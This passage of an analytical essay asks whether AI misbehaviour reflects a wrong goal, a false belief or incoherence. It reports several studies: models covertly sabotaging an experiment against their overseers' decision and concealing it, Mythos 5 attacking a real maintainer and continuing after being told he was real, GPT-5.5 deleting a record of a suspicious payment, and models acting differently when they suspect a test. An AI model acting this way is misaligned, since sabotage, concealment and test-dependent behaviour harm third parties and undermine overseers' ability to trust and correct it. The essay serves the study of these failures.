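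In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when they disagree with their instructions. In one fictional scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, but the project leader has decided to go ahead. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and used another model to classify what the agent did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models concealed nothing in 200 runs, though several interfered openly, including Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini admitted what it had done when the project leader asked direct questions. They still classify this as covert sabotage, so the label also covers agents whose concealment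 fails.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. They developed the scenario by searching for failures, especially in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another version might have affected other models more. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out rare behaviour. By the formula they use for their margins of error, a model with no cases could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

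### Whether the dispositional reading already covers these cases

A defender of Flint could say that such evaluations apply the dispositional reading, because the testers put a model in conditions with fewer obstacles and see what it does. If the simulated scenarios count as suitable conditions, Mythos 5 tends towards delivering the code, whatever a real maintainer would have done.

This reply works well for a blocked system but less well for a weak one, which would fail even with every obstacle removed. Giving the weak system more ability would change the system itself, as with the overcorrecting missile.

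The test can also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing tests. In the second case, their tendency to attack would be finkish, like the live wire whose power goes off whenever a conductor touches it.

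GPT-6 Astra creates the opposite difficulty. In 89% of its runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed nothing was real. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test affected concealment.

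### Attempts and honest mistakes

A failed act may also be an error rather than an attempt to do something forbidden. During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it believed this, it was misinformed, like Alice with her button. Claude did receive false information of this kind in earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated. Its instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

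An agent that has made an honest mistake should stop when it learns the truth, and Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would do so. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

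After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. But even after 16, it continued the attack in every observed run. With an explicit instruction not to attack as well, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results make it less likely that the model attacked because of an honest mistake about the maintainer, since correcting the mistake did not stop the attack. But they don't suggest that the model was determined to attack as an end in itself, because an explicit instruction usually stopped it. It seems to have been pursuing its assigned task by any route not expressly forbidden. However, the answers and the attacks came from separate runs, and a model's answers to questions may not reflect what guides it during a long task. Five other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people.

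The direction of the models' errors is further evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models used when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them the most. Careless reasoning would probably have produced some errors in the other direction too.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning that favours completing the task. The errors could also be one-sided because a model that has seen many simulated challenges simply expects the next one to be simulated. But as Mythos 5 got further into the task, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. A fixed expectation would not explain that increase.

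### Failures without a consistent goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because their behaviour serves no goal at all. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

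The crude missile shows how the measure works. In the table, every missile has a correction strength of 0.5 and starts exactly on line.

| Conditions | Where it ends up | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m gust, always to the right | 4 m right | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m gust, equally often to either side | 4 m right or 4 m left | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Biased sensor in still air | 10 m left | 100 | 0 | 0 |
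| Biased sensor and a 2 m gust to either side | 6 m left or 14 m left | 100 | 16 | 0.14 |

The first two rows describe the same missile, equally far off target in both. It appears to consistently pursue the wrong target in one row and to be completely incoherent in the other, only because the wind behaves differently. The measure therefore describes the pattern of a system's failures, which may be caused by something outside the system.

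Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, all of which are now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and they usually collected at least 30 answers to each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and the number of actions the models took. Even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate.

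Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that these networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

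They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance, but agents acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again. They explain the general pattern by arguing that variance accumulates over a long run unless something corrects it. A system without such correction recovers badly from perturbations, so a highly incoherent system is usually a poor optimizer by Flint's definition.

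Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and will less often involve consistently pursuing a misaligned goal. If they are right, many harmful acts that fail today will not be early signs of a goal that a stronger model would achieve, and the safety argument will apply to fewer systems.

### Criticisms of the incoherence findings

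Several critics think the paper's conclusion goes beyond its evidence. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argues that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the researchers shift between it and the word's ordinary meaning. A commenter on the same post saw little or no connection between the share of error due to variance and being an incoherent reasoner. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologized for sloppy wording in the blog post that accompanied the paper. He revised the post to make clear that the measure concerns only the relative contribution of variance to error, not how much error there is or how consistent successful runs are.

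*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the main experiment, which groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Longer reasoning goes with harder questions, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so difficulty might explain the result. Comparing answers to the same question removes that explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that has lost track of the problem may write more. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

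The measure is particularly misleading for rare acts. Suppose an agent should never do something but does it in a share p of its runs. If we score each run as 1 or 0, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = 1 − p

A payments agent that steals on one day in a hundred scores 0.99. It gets the same score whether it steals at random or waits for the day the bank's check is switched off.

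The error-incoherence score also depends on how the tester describes the act. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, which gives a score of 0.05. It concealed its interference in 11 runs, so the score for concealment is 0.45.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their study. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective or because that objective differs from what the developers wanted, and they believe their tasks involved little of the second kind. They worry that it would come to account for most of the errors of more capable models if developers specified the objective badly. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that something similar, training that favours completing tasks, is behind Mythos 5's behaviour, though they describe their evidence as indirect. The two studies therefore conflict less than they might seem to.

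### Telling a wrong goal from incoherence

Another scenario tested by Lynch and colleagues shows why different outcomes are not enough to establish incoherence. The founder of a failing company asks an agent to send investors a misleading figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent it and later deleted the record of a suspicious payment. In another, it refused. In a third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then warned the investors not to rely on the figure. Some of the difference between runs may therefore come from the information the model had.

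Replaying a run from the same point removes that difference. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this with the AISI incident. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

Across all of AISI's tests, by contrast, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 9 of 43 runs (21%). If we treat those runs as repetitions of one task, which is only roughly accurate, the model's error-incoherence is 0.79. From the replay point, it is 0.17. The behaviour looks erratic over whole runs but fairly consistent once the model's earlier efforts have failed.

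Replays alone cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief, since both can lead to the same act every time. Other tests can help:

| Test | A wrong goal | A false belief | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the same moment many times | Mostly the same act | Mostly the same act | Many different acts |
| Block the route the agent is using | It tries other routes to the same result | It tries other routes to the same result | Its next actions lead nowhere in particular |
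| Give it the correct facts | It continues | It stops | No consistent change |

On these tests, Mythos 5 looks more like a system with a goal than an incoherent one. It usually made the same choice from the same point, kept looking for alternatives when one approach failed, and continued after receiving the correct facts. But this evidence comes mainly from one incident, and strange combinations of beliefs and goals can still fit it.

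The tests also don't show whether the agent's goal was to complete the assigned challenge or something else that the attack would have served. To find out, researchers could replay that moment with a challenge that the attack would not help solve. An agent whose only goal was to complete the challenge would then have no reason to attack.
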